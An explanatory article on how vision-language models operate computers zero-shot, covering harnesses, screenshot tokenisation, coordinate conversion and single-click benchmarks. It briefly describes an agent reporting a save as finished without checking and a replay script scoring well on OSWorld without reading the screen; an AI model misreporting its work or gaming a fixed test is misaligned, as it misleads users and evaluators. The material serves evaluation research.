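# Zero-shot computer use by vision-language models: how well they click and type, and where they fail

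## What zero-shot computer use means

In computer use, an AI model operates ordinary software through the same interface that people use. It looks at the screen, clicks with a mouse pointer and types on a keyboard. Computer use is zero-shot when the model attempts a task without training on that task, application or website and without a demonstration of how to do it. "Zero-shot" comes from machine learning, where a "shot" is a worked example that a model receives before attempting a task.

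The approach is appealing because it needs no special connection between the model and each program. According to Anthropic's October 2024 note *Developing a computer use model*, developers until recently built tools to fit the model. A model that can click and type can use the tools people already have. OpenAI now offers its GPT-6 Astra model for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars, so a misplaced click can alter somebody's real records.

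A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, including commands for actions. It cannot operate a computer by itself. Software called the harness takes screenshots, passes them to the model and carries out the actions the model writes. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". Together, the model and harness form a computer-use agent, which can repeatedly see the screen and act on it. Many researchers call this a "GUI agent", after the graphical user interface of windows, menus and buttons.

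### One small task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to open the spreadsheet budget.xlsx, enter 450 in cell B7 and save the file. The harness sends the model this instruction and a screenshot of the desktop. The model writes a line or two of reasoning (the file's icon is near the top left, and a double click should open it), then a command to double-click at a point given as a pair of coordinates. The harness double-clicks there and sends back a new screenshot.

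If the spreadsheet is now open, the model outputs commands to click B7, then type 450 and press Enter, then press Ctrl+S. LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, may then show a box with the option to keep the Excel format, and it won't save the file until the agent responds. If the agent assumes the shortcut worked instead of checking the next screenshot and answering the box, it will report the task as finished while the old file is still on the disk.

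Anthropic's current developer guide, *Computer use tool*, calls this cycle the "agent loop". The guide lists 17 commands, including left click, drag, scroll, type, key press, wait and zoom. The model may send several commands together. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because typed text goes to whatever the preceding click selected. The loop ends when the model's reply contains no action or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds. The model sees nothing between screenshots. In 2024 Anthropic compared this to a flipbook and warned that the model could miss a notification that appears only briefly.

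Besides relaying messages, the harness converts the model's output. Models from different companies use different names for actions, and the harness for *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents on a Linux desktop, translates them into one common set. A harness that shrinks screenshots before sending them must also scale the model's coordinates back up, or clicks will land in the wrong place. A missed click can therefore come from a fault in the harness rather than the model's poor aim.

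*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of tasks on real desktops, describes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot. The agent's action $a_t$ moves the computer to a new state $s_{t+1}$, which produces the next observation. "Partially observable" means that the screenshot shows only part of the state. It doesn't show the contents of the file on the disk, for example. The loop stops when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it runs out of steps, and a script then inspects the resulting files and settings.

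Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, write the model's part in this as a policy. Leaving out the memory component that they add, it is

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, h_t, o_t),$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $h_t$ a short history of recent screenshots and actions, and $o_t$ the current screenshot. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution. The same agent can therefore complete a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday with nothing on the computer changed. The recorded sequence of screenshots, reasoning and actions in one run is a trajectory. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents' speed, defines a task accordingly: an environment, a starting state, an instruction, and a function that scores the trajectory and the final state.

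Some agents receive an accessibility tree as well as a picture of the screen. The tree is a text description of the elements on screen, made for the screen readers that blind people use. It might list a button, its name and whether it is active. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of healthcare administration tasks, agents with access to the tree pick an element by its identifier, while agents that have only screenshots must also work out where it is on the screen. Finding the place that an instruction or intention refers to is called grounding, and a good accessibility tree removes most of that work. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GUI-360°* that desktop programs often lack a good one.

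Many harnesses also give the model a command line or let it run code. An agent can then change a spreadsheet cell with a short script instead of clicking, so a completed task is not always evidence of skill with a mouse.

### General and specialised models

Most well-known models that operate computers are general ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which also write code, answer questions and summarise documents. Researchers have built other models specially for interfaces. *Work Agents* (2026) describes one called SeeClick, which received extra training in locating screen elements from a screenshot and an instruction. This training improved its performance on later tasks. *Learn from Move* (2026) also distinguishes general models from specialised ones in its experiments, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in the first group and GUI-Owl and DART-GUI in the second.

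The two kinds of model can also work together. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes the lab's repaired version of OSWorld, puts agent frameworks in a separate category. In such a framework, a general model may decide what to do while a specialised model finds the point to click. The framework's score measures the combination, so it is weak evidence of how well the general model would aim on its own.

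Researchers often call general vision-language models (VLMs) "zero-shot" as a group. *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026), for example, has one heading in its result tables for "zero-shot general VLMs" and others for models specialised in interfaces. The label made sense when general models had hardly any training in computer use, but it should now be used more carefully.

### What "zero-shot" can and cannot mean

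Until late 2024, general models could not reliably operate a screen. The software developer Simon Willison noted in October 2024 that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not give coordinates on a screenshot. Anthropic's first model with this skill learned it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Its developers said they were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Almost any website or office program was therefore new to the model, at least for clicking.

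Developers have since made computer use a regular part of training. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.4 received new training for computer use, and later models will build on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on computer-use environments in its review of training data. In July 2025, however, XLANG Lab observed that some general models had become better at operating computers without training for it, apparently through better reasoning. The lab attributed the leading models' success mainly to large collections of recorded human trajectories.

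So a model tested zero-shot today has already practised clicking a great deal, and the claim is only that its practice did not include the thing being tested. The significance of the result depends on how new that thing is to the model. Following a new instruction in a familiar spreadsheet program is much easier than using a program the model has never encountered. A model may also have read dozens of tutorials for a program without ever having operated it. It seems reasonable to count such a model as a beginner, as we would a person who had only read the manual.

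An evaluator's methods are easier to determine. Mu and colleagues ran existing models on office tasks without adapting them, and separately fine-tuned models (trained them further) on data from the same collection. Only the first set of runs is zero-shot. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) states that it used 222 selected OSWorld tasks for both training and evaluation. That is a legitimate way to study a training method, but the scores are not comparable with zero-shot ones. Anthropic advises developers to include example screenshots and commands from successful runs in prompts for repeatable tasks. This is sensible in a product, but in a test such a prompt gives the model a demonstration, so the result is no longer zero-shot.

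A model tested zero-shot may still have seen the test tasks during training. If a developer publishes the training data, researchers can search it for test items. For closed models, they can only check indirectly, for example by hiding part of a test question and seeing whether the model fills in the exact missing words. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes this method. Anthropic's system card describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Outsiders cannot tell from that description whether the data included a given spreadsheet task.

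*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse: tuning a model towards a known test by practising on similar examples, and letting the test's own items into the training data. The evidence for the second is strong in some models. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out others that weren't in its input. In all, it reproduced 96 percent of the set, including the reference solutions. In a different probe, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what looked like rules from the hidden grading tests on nine of 63 command-line tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. None of these tests involves clicking on a screen, and two models don't represent the whole field, but the results show that we can't simply assume public tests stay out of training data.

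OSWorld is vulnerable in the same way because its tasks are public, and some originally came from forums and tutorials. In a review of the benchmark, the research group Epoch AI rated its contamination risk as medium. It also suspected that the major developers train on data from every available operating system, so evaluators cannot assume that an unusual desktop will be unfamiliar to a model.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* how much prior exposure could raise a score. They recorded successful runs by a leading model on OSWorld and wrote a small script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. The script did slightly better than the model it copied. This was possible because OSWorld returns the computer to the same starting state every time. If a model completes a task on half its attempts,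 three attempts will include at least one success with probability $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, and a recording of that success then works every time. The script nearly always failed on the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data, the visual theme and the starting screen.

The script was built with its recordings, so the experiment is not evidence that any commercial model has memorised OSWorld. It does show that a program can score high on a fixed public test without reading the screen at all. For closed models, then, "zero-shot" is best taken to mean that the evaluator supplied no training or demonstrations. Whether the task was new to the model is usually unknown.

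### What has to go right at each step

Regardless of its training, a model must do four things on each pass through the loop: read the state of the screen, choose the next operation, locate the target of that operation and check the result. Choi and colleagues similarly link kinds of failure to stages of a step, and all of these failures can occur in the spreadsheet task.

Reading the state means knowing what is open, what is selected and what has already happened. Choi and colleagues illustrate a run in which an agent misread a spreadsheet and put a formula in the total hours column instead of the total earnings column.

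Choosing the next operation requires both a plan and knowledge of the software. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) divides that knowledge into what interface elements do, how to interact with them, and how whole procedures run. The hard cases are often operations that the current screen doesn't show, such as a shortcut or an item in a closed menu. Another agent in the study by Choi and colleagues needed to create a bookmark folder and pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar.

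Grounding, in the narrow sense, means locating the target, such as putting the pointer on cell B7 when that is the cell to click. An agent that clicks B8 instead may have aimed badly or mistaken B8 for the right cell. Choi and colleagues count a grounding error only when the model's written reasoning identifies the correct target but the click misses it. A test that records only the click position cannot distinguish these errors.

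Checking the result of an action is harder on a screen than on a command line. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that a command returns an exit code, a number that reports success or failure, whereas a screenshot has no such explicit signal. The agent has to compare the new screenshot with what it expected. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot and judge the outcome after every step. Choi and colleagues class an unnoticed failure as a misunderstanding of the task, but it should be treated separately because the evidence for it appears only after the action.

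Failing to check whether an action worked does more harm in longer tasks. If errors at different steps are independent, an agent that gets 98 percent of steps right and never repairs a mistake would finish a 50-step task only about 36 percent of the time ($0.98^{50}$). An agent that notices its mistakes can often undo them. One that doesn't check may also click the same unresponsive spot repeatedly without noticing that nothing has changed, which is called feedback-blind repetition.

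## How a screenshot becomes a click or a keystroke

To click, an agent converts a screenshot into a line of text, then converts that text into a signal to the operating system. Each conversion can lose detail or shift a position, so a model that has picked the right target can still click the wrong place.

### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the screenshot must be converted to the same form. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, does this with three components. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers that summarises each patch's appearance. A merger then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. The third component, the language model, receives the visual tokens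 in the same sequence as the words. The designers also feed information from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so that fine detail arrives along with the more abstract summary.

*CutVerse* (2026), a test of agents on video- and image-editing software, ran Qwen3-VL on screenshots with sides rounded to multiples of 32 pixels, the width of one merged block. A screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels then takes roughly 900 tokens. Anthropic counts in squares of 28 pixels, so an image of width $w$ and height $h$ takes

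$$N = \lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1280 by 720 that is 46 × 26 = 1,196. An icon eight pixels wide fills about a twelfth of one such square, so a single token may have to represent the icon together with parts of its neighbours.

A sequence has no rows or columns, so the model also needs each token's position on the screen. Qwen3-VL adds this information in both the encoder and the language model. *AQuaUI* (2026), a method that speeds up agents by dropping some visual tokens, depends on it. The remaining tokens must keep their original positions, or the model would treat them as adjacent and get their locations wrong.

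Harnesses shrink screenshots partly because more tokens make requests slower and more expensive, and partly because providers set limits. Anthropic's recent models accept at most 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 visual tokens, while a 3840 by 2160 screenshot would need 10,764 tokens. By mid-2026, OpenAI's guide allowed up to 10.24 million pixels at full detail, enough for that screenshot, and recommended full detail because it improves click accuracy. When full detail uses too many tokens, OpenAI suggests shrinking the screenshot to 1440 by 900 or 1600 by 900.

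Older models received far less visual detail. The first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and compressed it to 256 features, according to *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant* (2024). A 24-pixel-wide icon on a 3840-pixel-wide screen would shrink to less than three pixels wide.

Shrinking a screenshot also causes misplaced clicks when the harness doesn't account for it. Anthropic's service used to reduce oversized images silently, so the model gave coordinates for the small version and the harness applied them to the large one. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls this mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The company's current computer-use tool rejects oversized images instead.

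Screenshots can leave out things that are on the screen. For example, the operating system draws some dropdown menus, so a harness that captures only the web page misses them. The agent then seems unable to use these menus because it cannot see them.

### Writing the action

The visual tokens join the instruction $I$ and the history $h_t$, and the model draws its next action $a_t$ from the policy $\pi$ of Choi and colleagues. The action is itself a string of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, which the model writes one at a time, so its probability given the current screenshot $o_t$ is a product:

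$$\pi(a_t \mid I, h_t, o_t) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(w_j \mid w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}, I, h_t, o_t).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the next token given everything before it, so the order in which the model writes matters. *CutVerse* prompts Claude to write an observation and its reasoning before the action, which makes the coordinates depend on the plan it has just stated.

Anthropic advises developers to put the instruction before the screenshot because this makes clicks more accurate. The likely reason is that most language models process input in one direction. If the instruction to click the Submit button comes first, the model can use it while processing the screenshot.

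In this scheme, the model writes coordinates as ordinary text. It is usually trained to reproduce the coordinates of the target's centre token by token, and *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this method. The training penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the correct token and doesn't measure how far away a wrong answer would land. That distance matters on the screen, where writing 805 instead of 804 moves a click by one pixel and writing 904 moves it by a hundred. Some researchers have tried replacing written coordinates altogether.

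The history uses up space quickly, since each screenshot sent to Claude adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. Harnesses therefore drop old screenshots, and the details differ from one model to the next even within a single test. These are the settings that *CutVerse* used:

| Model | Screenshot size | Coordinates | Form of the action | History kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1280 × 720 | Pixels | JSON (named fields) | 10 screenshots |
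| Qwen3-VL-32B | Sides rounded to multiples of 32 | 0–999 | JSON inside XML tags | 4 turns |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 1920 × 1080 | 0–1000 | Python-style function call | 5 screenshots |
| EvoCUA-32B | Sides rounded to multiples of 32 | 0–999 | Reasoning, then code or XML | 4 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Longer side at most 1280 | 0–1000 | JSON | 5 screenshots |

For Claude and Gemini, a short text placeholder replaces each older screenshot, so an agent that needs a figure it saw fifteen steps earlier has only what it wrote about it at the time. UI-TARS received more than twice as many pixels per screenshot as Claude. A difference between two models' scores on such a test is partly due to their different settings.

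### Pixels or a fixed range

Claude gives positions in pixels of the screenshot it received, counted from the top left corner. If the screenshot measures $w$ by $h$ and the real screen $W$ by $H$, the harness converts a point $(x, y)$ to

$$X = x \cdot \frac{W}{w}, \qquad Y = y \cdot \frac{H}{h}.$$

Google's Gemini models use a fixed range instead, with 0 at one edge of the picture and 1000 at the other. The conversion in Google's current guide is

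$$X = \frac{x}{1000} \cdot W, \qquad Y = \frac{y}{1000} \cdot H,$$

and the size of the screenshot drops out. The Qwen Team moved to the same kind of range with Qwen3-VL. Its reasons were that such coordinates cope better with images of different sizes and shapes, and that they are easier for other software to use.

A fixed range gives a coarser grid on large screens. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one step in the range covers 3.84 pixels, while one pixel in a screenshot scaled down to 1280 pixels wide covers 3. Rounding to the nearest step or pixel shifts a click by less than two screen pixels in either case, which hardly matters for most buttons.

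Confusing the two systems matters much more. The centre of a 1280 by 720 screenshot is (640, 360) in pixels and (500, 500) in the fixed range. A harness that reads the second pair as pixels will click well to the left of the centre and below it. Using the wrong divisor causes smaller errors. An earlier version of Google's guide gave the range as 0 to 999 but divided by 1000 in its sample code, while *CutVerse* divides Qwen3-VL's coordinates by 999. On the large screen, the two formulas differ by almost four pixels at the far edge. Apple's high-resolution displays can also cause errors, because a screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse's coordinate system.

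### A small icon on a large screen

Suppose the screen is 3840 by 2160 pixels and the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720, a factor of three in each direction. An icon that is 24 pixels wide and centred at (2412, 612) on the screen becomes 8 pixels wide and centred at (804, 204) in the reduced image.

The model identifies the right icon but writes (809, 204), five pixels to the right of the icon's centre. The harness multiplies both coordinates by three and clicks at (2427, 612), 15 pixels from the centre. The icon extends only 12 pixels to either side, so the click misses by three pixels and activates whatever is next to the icon.

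In general, if the harness shrinks the image by a factor $s$, an error of $e$ pixels in the reduced image becomes $e \cdot s$ pixels on the screen. A click aimed at the centre of a target of real width $b$ misses when

$$e \cdot s > \frac{b}{2}.$$

For this icon the limit is four pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide. A fixed range doesn't help, because the same aim corresponds to about 632 on a scale of 1000 and produces the same click. A larger screenshot may help. At Anthropic's newer limit of 2,576 pixels the factor is about 1.5, so the icon is 16 pixels wide and a five-pixel error becomes only 7.5 pixels on the screen, which is a hit. (The model's error may not stay at five pixels in a larger image, of course, so this is an illustration and not a prediction.)

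Anthropic gives a similar example of a 16-pixel checkbox shrinking to about 5 pixels. It advises enlarging the controls or letting the model zoom in on part of the screen. It also warns against changing the image's aspect ratio. Squeezing the same screen into 1024 by 768 pixels would shrink the icon to about 6.4 pixels wide and 8.5 tall, and the harness would need different scaling factors for horizontal and vertical coordinates.

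The pattern of missed clicks can help identify the cause. Clicks that all miss on the same side usually result from a conversion fault in the harness. Anthropic associates near misses around a small target with lost detail, and clicks on an entirely different element with an unclear instruction or a similar-looking neighbour. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent that should click "Review details" on an invoice clicks "Pay now" instead, an error that better scaling would probably not have prevented.

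### The usual actions

The core set of actions is much the same from one provider to the next:

| Action | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Click | Moves the pointer to a point and presses a mouse button |
| Double click | Presses the button twice in quick succession |
| Drag | Presses the button at one point, moves the pointer and releases it at another |
| Scroll | Moves the pointer to a point and turns the mouse wheel |
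| Type | Sends a string of characters, as if from the keyboard |
| Key combination | Presses one or more keys together, such as Ctrl+S |
| Wait | Pauses before the next action |

OpenAI's tool has nine actions: these seven, moving the pointer without clicking, and taking a screenshot. Its sample code translates a click into one instruction to move the pointer and another to press the button, and a double click into two presses a tenth of a second apart.

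Left clicks are the most common action in nearly every type of *CutVerse* task, but arranging clips on a timeline involves slightly more key presses than clicks, and a quarter of the actions in masking tasks are drags. Editing programs also require people to hold a key while moving the mouse, for instance to keep a line straight. An agent can do this only if its action set allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic let a mouse action specify keys to hold down, and EvoCUA has separate commands for pressing and releasing a key. *CutVerse* attributes part of its agents' failures to action sets that handle such combinations poorly. That is plausible, but the tasks are also longer and need finer aim, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

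OpenAI's older tool allowed one action per call, but its current one, like Anthropic's, accepts a list of actions. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks on a search box, types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot. Sending the three actions together saves two round trips between the harness and the model, but the model has to decide what to type before it sees the result of the click.

Stopping the batch at the first failure doesn't protect against misplaced clicks, because an action fails only when the harness can't carry it out, for example when the coordinates lie outside the screen. If the model clicks an empty patch of background, the harness returns the same short "OK" as for a click on the right button and goes on to the next action. Only a screenshot can reveal the mistake, and in a batch the screenshot usually comes last.

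### Where typed text goes

A click command specifies where to click, but a typing command usually contains only the text. The operating system sends the keystrokes to whichever window and field has the keyboard focus, which a program normally shows with a blinking cursor or an outline. Clicking on a field before typing gives it the focus.

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a spreadsheet that lists purchases of paper, ink and tape. The agent has to fill in the June total in cell C5, so it clicks inside the cell, types 200 and presses Enter. If the click landed one row higher, the agent would overwrite the June figure for tape, which is 18, even though it had calculated and typed the total correctly.

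How much damage a misplaced click does depends on the harness. In Google's sample code, the typing command can include a point. The harness clicks there, selects everything in the field, deletes it and types the new text. This is convenient for replacing an old entry in a form, but if the click misses and the focus is on a document, the harness selects and deletes the whole document. Even when the model gives no point, the harness clears whatever has the focus before it types. It selects the text with the Apple keyboard shortcut. On a system where those keys select nothing, it would delete a single character and add the new text to the old.

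Key combinations also depend on the focus. Ctrl+S saves the file in the active window, which may not be the one the agent was editing. Anthropic recommends keyboard shortcuts for tiny checkboxes, dropdown menus and scrollbars, since the agent doesn't have to click a precise spot. But the focus still has to be in the right place, and on a crowded screen it can be harder to see than a button.

A harness can reduce the risk of typing in the wrong place when the program is known in advance. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, the software selects the text editor before every action, so keystrokes can't go elsewhere. A general agent that moves between programs has no fixed destination, so it needs an extra step to check the cursor or outline in a new screenshot before typing.

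### The delay between seeing and acting

The computer keeps running while the harness sends the screenshot and the model processes it and writes its answer, so the screen may have changed by the time the click takes place. A web page may finish loading and push a button further down, a notification may cover the corner of a window, or a menu may close. The click still goes to the old position and hits whatever is there now. In OSWorld's description of the loop, the action $a_t$ applies to the state $s_t$ that produced the screenshot. On a real computer it applies to a slightly later state, and OSWorld's formula doesn't account for the difference.

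The delay depends heavily on how much the model writes. Artificial Analysis estimated the writing time for an average office task at 1.5 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, 7.8 minutes for Claude Opus 5.5 and about an hour for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Those totals cover many steps, so they don't give the delay before any one click, but they do show that careful reasoning takes time as well as money. For its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic found that computer use was no more accurate at the highest reasoning setting than at the second highest.

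Programs take time to respond to an action, so a screenshot taken too early shows the old state. An agent that clicks on a browser icon and sees an unchanged desktop may treat the click as a miss and repeat it, which opens a second window. In the instructions for its first computer-use tool, which Willison published in October 2024, Anthropic told the model to take another screenshot if Firefox didn't appear after a click.

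Harnesses now usually pause before they take the next screenshot. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click. Google's waits up to five seconds for a web page to load and then one second more. The model can also output a wait action, which lasts two seconds in OpenAI's sample code and up to 300 seconds in Anthropic's tool. No fixed pause suits every program, because one second is longer than a checkbox needs and may be far too short for a large file to load. A one-second pause after each step also adds 50 seconds to a 50-step task.

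Pausing makes the next screenshot more reliable, but the screen can still change while the model works on its answer. OpenAI advises developers to give the model a new screenshot whenever the interface's state is uncertain. Batching clicks conflicts with this advice, because the last click in a batch is based on a screenshot taken before the first.

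## Tests of a single click

Single-click tests isolate grounding from most of the rest of computer use. The model receives one screenshot and one instruction, such as "Close the top notification bar", and answers with one point. The screen does not change while the model works, there are no earlier steps to go wrong, and no harness carries out the click. An annotator has already drawn a box around the target, and a script checks whether the point lies inside it.

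The standard score is click-point accuracy, the share of predicted clicks that fall inside the marked region. If a test has $N$ items, and the model predicts the point $(x_i, y_i)$ for an item whose marked region is $B_i$, the score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[(x_i, y_i) \in B_i\big],$$

where the bold 1 equals one for a point inside the region and zero otherwise. A click one pixel outside the box scores zero, and so does a click on the opposite side of the screen.

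### Three public tests

*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScreenSpot, a set of more than 600 screenshots and 1,200 instructions from phones, desktop computers and websites. General models did badly at first. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, hit 16.2 percent of the targets, while the specialised model SeeClick hit 53.4 percent. Icons were harder than text. On desktop screenshots, SeeClick hit 72.2 percent of the text targets but only 30.0 percent of the icons and other controls without text.

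Many ScreenSpot images are crops from a larger screen, which makes the targets look big. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *ScreenSpot-Pro*, by asking people with at least five years' experience of a program to capture screenshots during their normal work and mark the targets as they went. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, covering 23 professional and office programs and three operating systems. The average target fills 0.07 percent of the image, compared with 2.01 percent in ScreenSpot. On a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, a square target would be 76 pixels wide at the ScreenSpot-Pro average and 408 pixels wide at the ScreenSpot average.

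The best model in the first round, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9 percent, and GPT-4o scored 0.8 percent. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1 percent of the text targets but 4.0 percent of the icons. Li and colleagues suggest that professional icons have specialised meanings that rarely appear on the web pages many models learn from. Resolution also mattered. When OS-Atlas-7B received an enlarged crop around its first guess and predicted again, its score rose to 40.2 percent.

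*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that such high resolutions are rare in ordinary use, and that leading models had already reached about 90 percent on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot. The paper introduces OSWorld-G, a test of 564 items on screenshots from earlier models' runs on OSWorld, at ordinary screen sizes. The items cover matching text, recognising elements, understanding the layout and fine manipulation, such as placing the cursor between two characters. Fine manipulation was the hardest category for every model tested. The highest-scoring model, Seed1.5-VL, scored 73.9 percent on matching text and 47.0 percent on fine manipulation.

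In another 54 items, the instruction is impossible to carry out, for example because it mentions Firefox when no Firefox icon is on the screen, so the correct answer is to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused in 38.9 percent of these cases, and eight of the 13 models never refused. A model that never refuses will click something even when the plan behind the click is mistaken, which is a serious fault in an agent that acts on its own instructions.

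Xie and colleagues also rewrote every instruction so that it needed no knowledge of the software. For instance, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Accuracy generally rose with the same targets and screenshots, so some of the original misses must have come from failing to identify which element the instruction referred to.

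### Where the best general models stand

Newer models have surpassed these early results. In September 2026, OpenAI reported ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 92.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, all without tools. *GroundAnything* (2026), which describes a fast model for locating things in images, separately reports 93.17 percent for Astra. It also reports that Astra scores higher than the paper's own model on two other benchmarks, ScreenSpot-v2, where that model gets 95.60 percent, and OSWorld-G, where it gets 81.21 percent.

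| Test | Best general model at first | Best specialised model at first | GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | GPT-4V, 16.2% | SeeClick, 53.4% | Above 95.6% (on v2) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | MiniCPM-V, 3.0% | OS-Atlas-7B, 18.9% | About 93% |
| OSWorld-G | Seed1.5-VL, 62.9% | UI-TARS-72B, 57.1% | Above 81.2% |

The older tests no longer separate good models from excellent ones. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that a model with nine billion parameters scored 94.10 percent on ScreenSpot-v2 but 55.22 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro.

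ScreenSpot-Pro has been public since January 2025, so some of the rise could come from models having seen its items in training. Results on a newer test suggest that this isn't the main reason. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested models on screenshots from 100 professional programs, and Claude Fable 5 scored 82.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 82.0 percent. Fable did somewhat worse than on ScreenSpot-Pro, and Sol did somewhat better. The comparison is rough because the PointerBench images are much smaller, at 1024 by 768 pixels.

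Models still often miss finer targets. Fable scored 97.6 percent on PointerBench's spreadsheet tasks, but 78.1 percent on the thin handles for resizing rows. On text documents it scored 69.6 percent. About a quarter of the text tasks require a tight box around a passage instead of a click, which lowers the average, but Fable also had trouble with precise clicks. It hit 90.2 percent of whole words, 70.4 percent of single characters and 64.7 percent of carets, the thin gaps where a text cursor goes. No leading model hit more than half of the carets just before, just after or between words. An agent is therefore much more likely to fail when inserting a missing comma than when pressing a button.

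Sacco and colleagues also had a problem with the two coordinate systems. They told every model to answer in pixels, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on its usual scale of 0 to 1000 and scored 3.1 percent. After they converted its answers, it scored 78.1 percent. The first score mainly reflects Gemini's failure to follow the format instruction, so it is a very poor measure of whether the model could find the target.

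In the professional programs, icons made up 38.0 percent of the examples but 57.3 percent of the failures, pooled over the models. This is a different weakness from missing a caret, which is easy to understand but hard to hit. An icon may be large enough to hit but easy to confuse with another. Telling these two kinds of error apart requires a record of where the wrong clicks landed.

### Where wrong clicks land

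The most detailed record of this kind is in the ConClick study of October 2026. Zhang and colleagues ran ten models on five datasets: ScreenSpot-Pro, the OSWorld-G items that have a target, MMBench-GUI L2, UI-Vision, and 5,000 examples held out from the Click100K training collection. The datasets contain 16,164 items in total, so the ten models made 161,640 predictions.

The researchers classified each wrong click in two ways. They first determined whether it had landed on another interface element or on the background, using OmniParser-v2, a program that detects the elements in a screenshot. They then checked whether it was near the target, meaning inside a rectangle centred on the target and three times as wide and as high. For a 24-pixel icon, the rectangle measures 72 by 72 pixels. Together these make four types of error:

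| | On another element | On the background |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the rectangle | Near-element, such as the next button in a toolbar | Near-background, such as the gap beside a button |
| Outside the rectangle | Far-element, such as a similar button in another panel | Far-background, such as an empty part of the page |

About 74 to 88 percent of the wrong clicks, depending on the dataset, hit another element. Clicks on an element far from the target were the largest group of errors for every model on every dataset.

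Elements cover a good part of most screens, so some wrong clicks would hit one by chance. To estimate how many, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the area outside the target elements covered in the screenshots each model got wrong. Random clicks there would have hit an element about 23 to 39 percent of the time, far less often than the models' wrong clicks did.

Different models also made the same mistakes. On 55 to 79 percent of the items that at least two models got wrong, two or more clicked the same distractor (a wrong element chosen instead of the target). On 13 to 28 percent of the items that at least five got wrong, five or more clicked the same distractor. Several of the ten models are built on Alibaba's Qwen models, so their errors aren't fully independent. Even so, a typical screen has dozens of wrong elements, and unrelated aiming errors would rarely lead several models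 to click the same one.

These results suggest that the models more often chose the wrong element than aimed badly at the right one. A model with poor aim would scatter its clicks around the target and often hit the gaps between controls. These models mostly hit something clickable, usually outside the area right around the target, and often the same thing that other models hit. The experiment with reworded instructions on OSWorld-G supports this, since a clearer description of the target should help a model choose the right element but shouldn't improve its aim.

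The evidence has two weaknesses. First, random clicking over the whole screen is an easy baseline to beat, because controls come in clusters. A slightly misaimed click in a crowded toolbar will probably hit another button, so scattering clicks around the target would be a fairer comparison. Second, "far" is relative to the target's size. For the 24-pixel icon, a click 40 pixels to one side counts as far, though it may be only one or two buttons away.

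Aim does matter to some extent. Zhang and colleagues compared the density of errors inside and outside the rectangle. If the rectangle covers a share $a$ of the screen and contains a share $e$ of the wrong clicks, the ratio of the two densities is

$$R = \frac{e/a}{(1-e)/(1-a)}.$$

$R$ was never below 2.7 for any of the ten models on any of the five datasets, with any of the four rectangle sizes. So although more of the wrong clicks land far from the target, they are more densely packed near it. Either poor aim or confusion between similar-looking neighbouring icons would produce this clustering.

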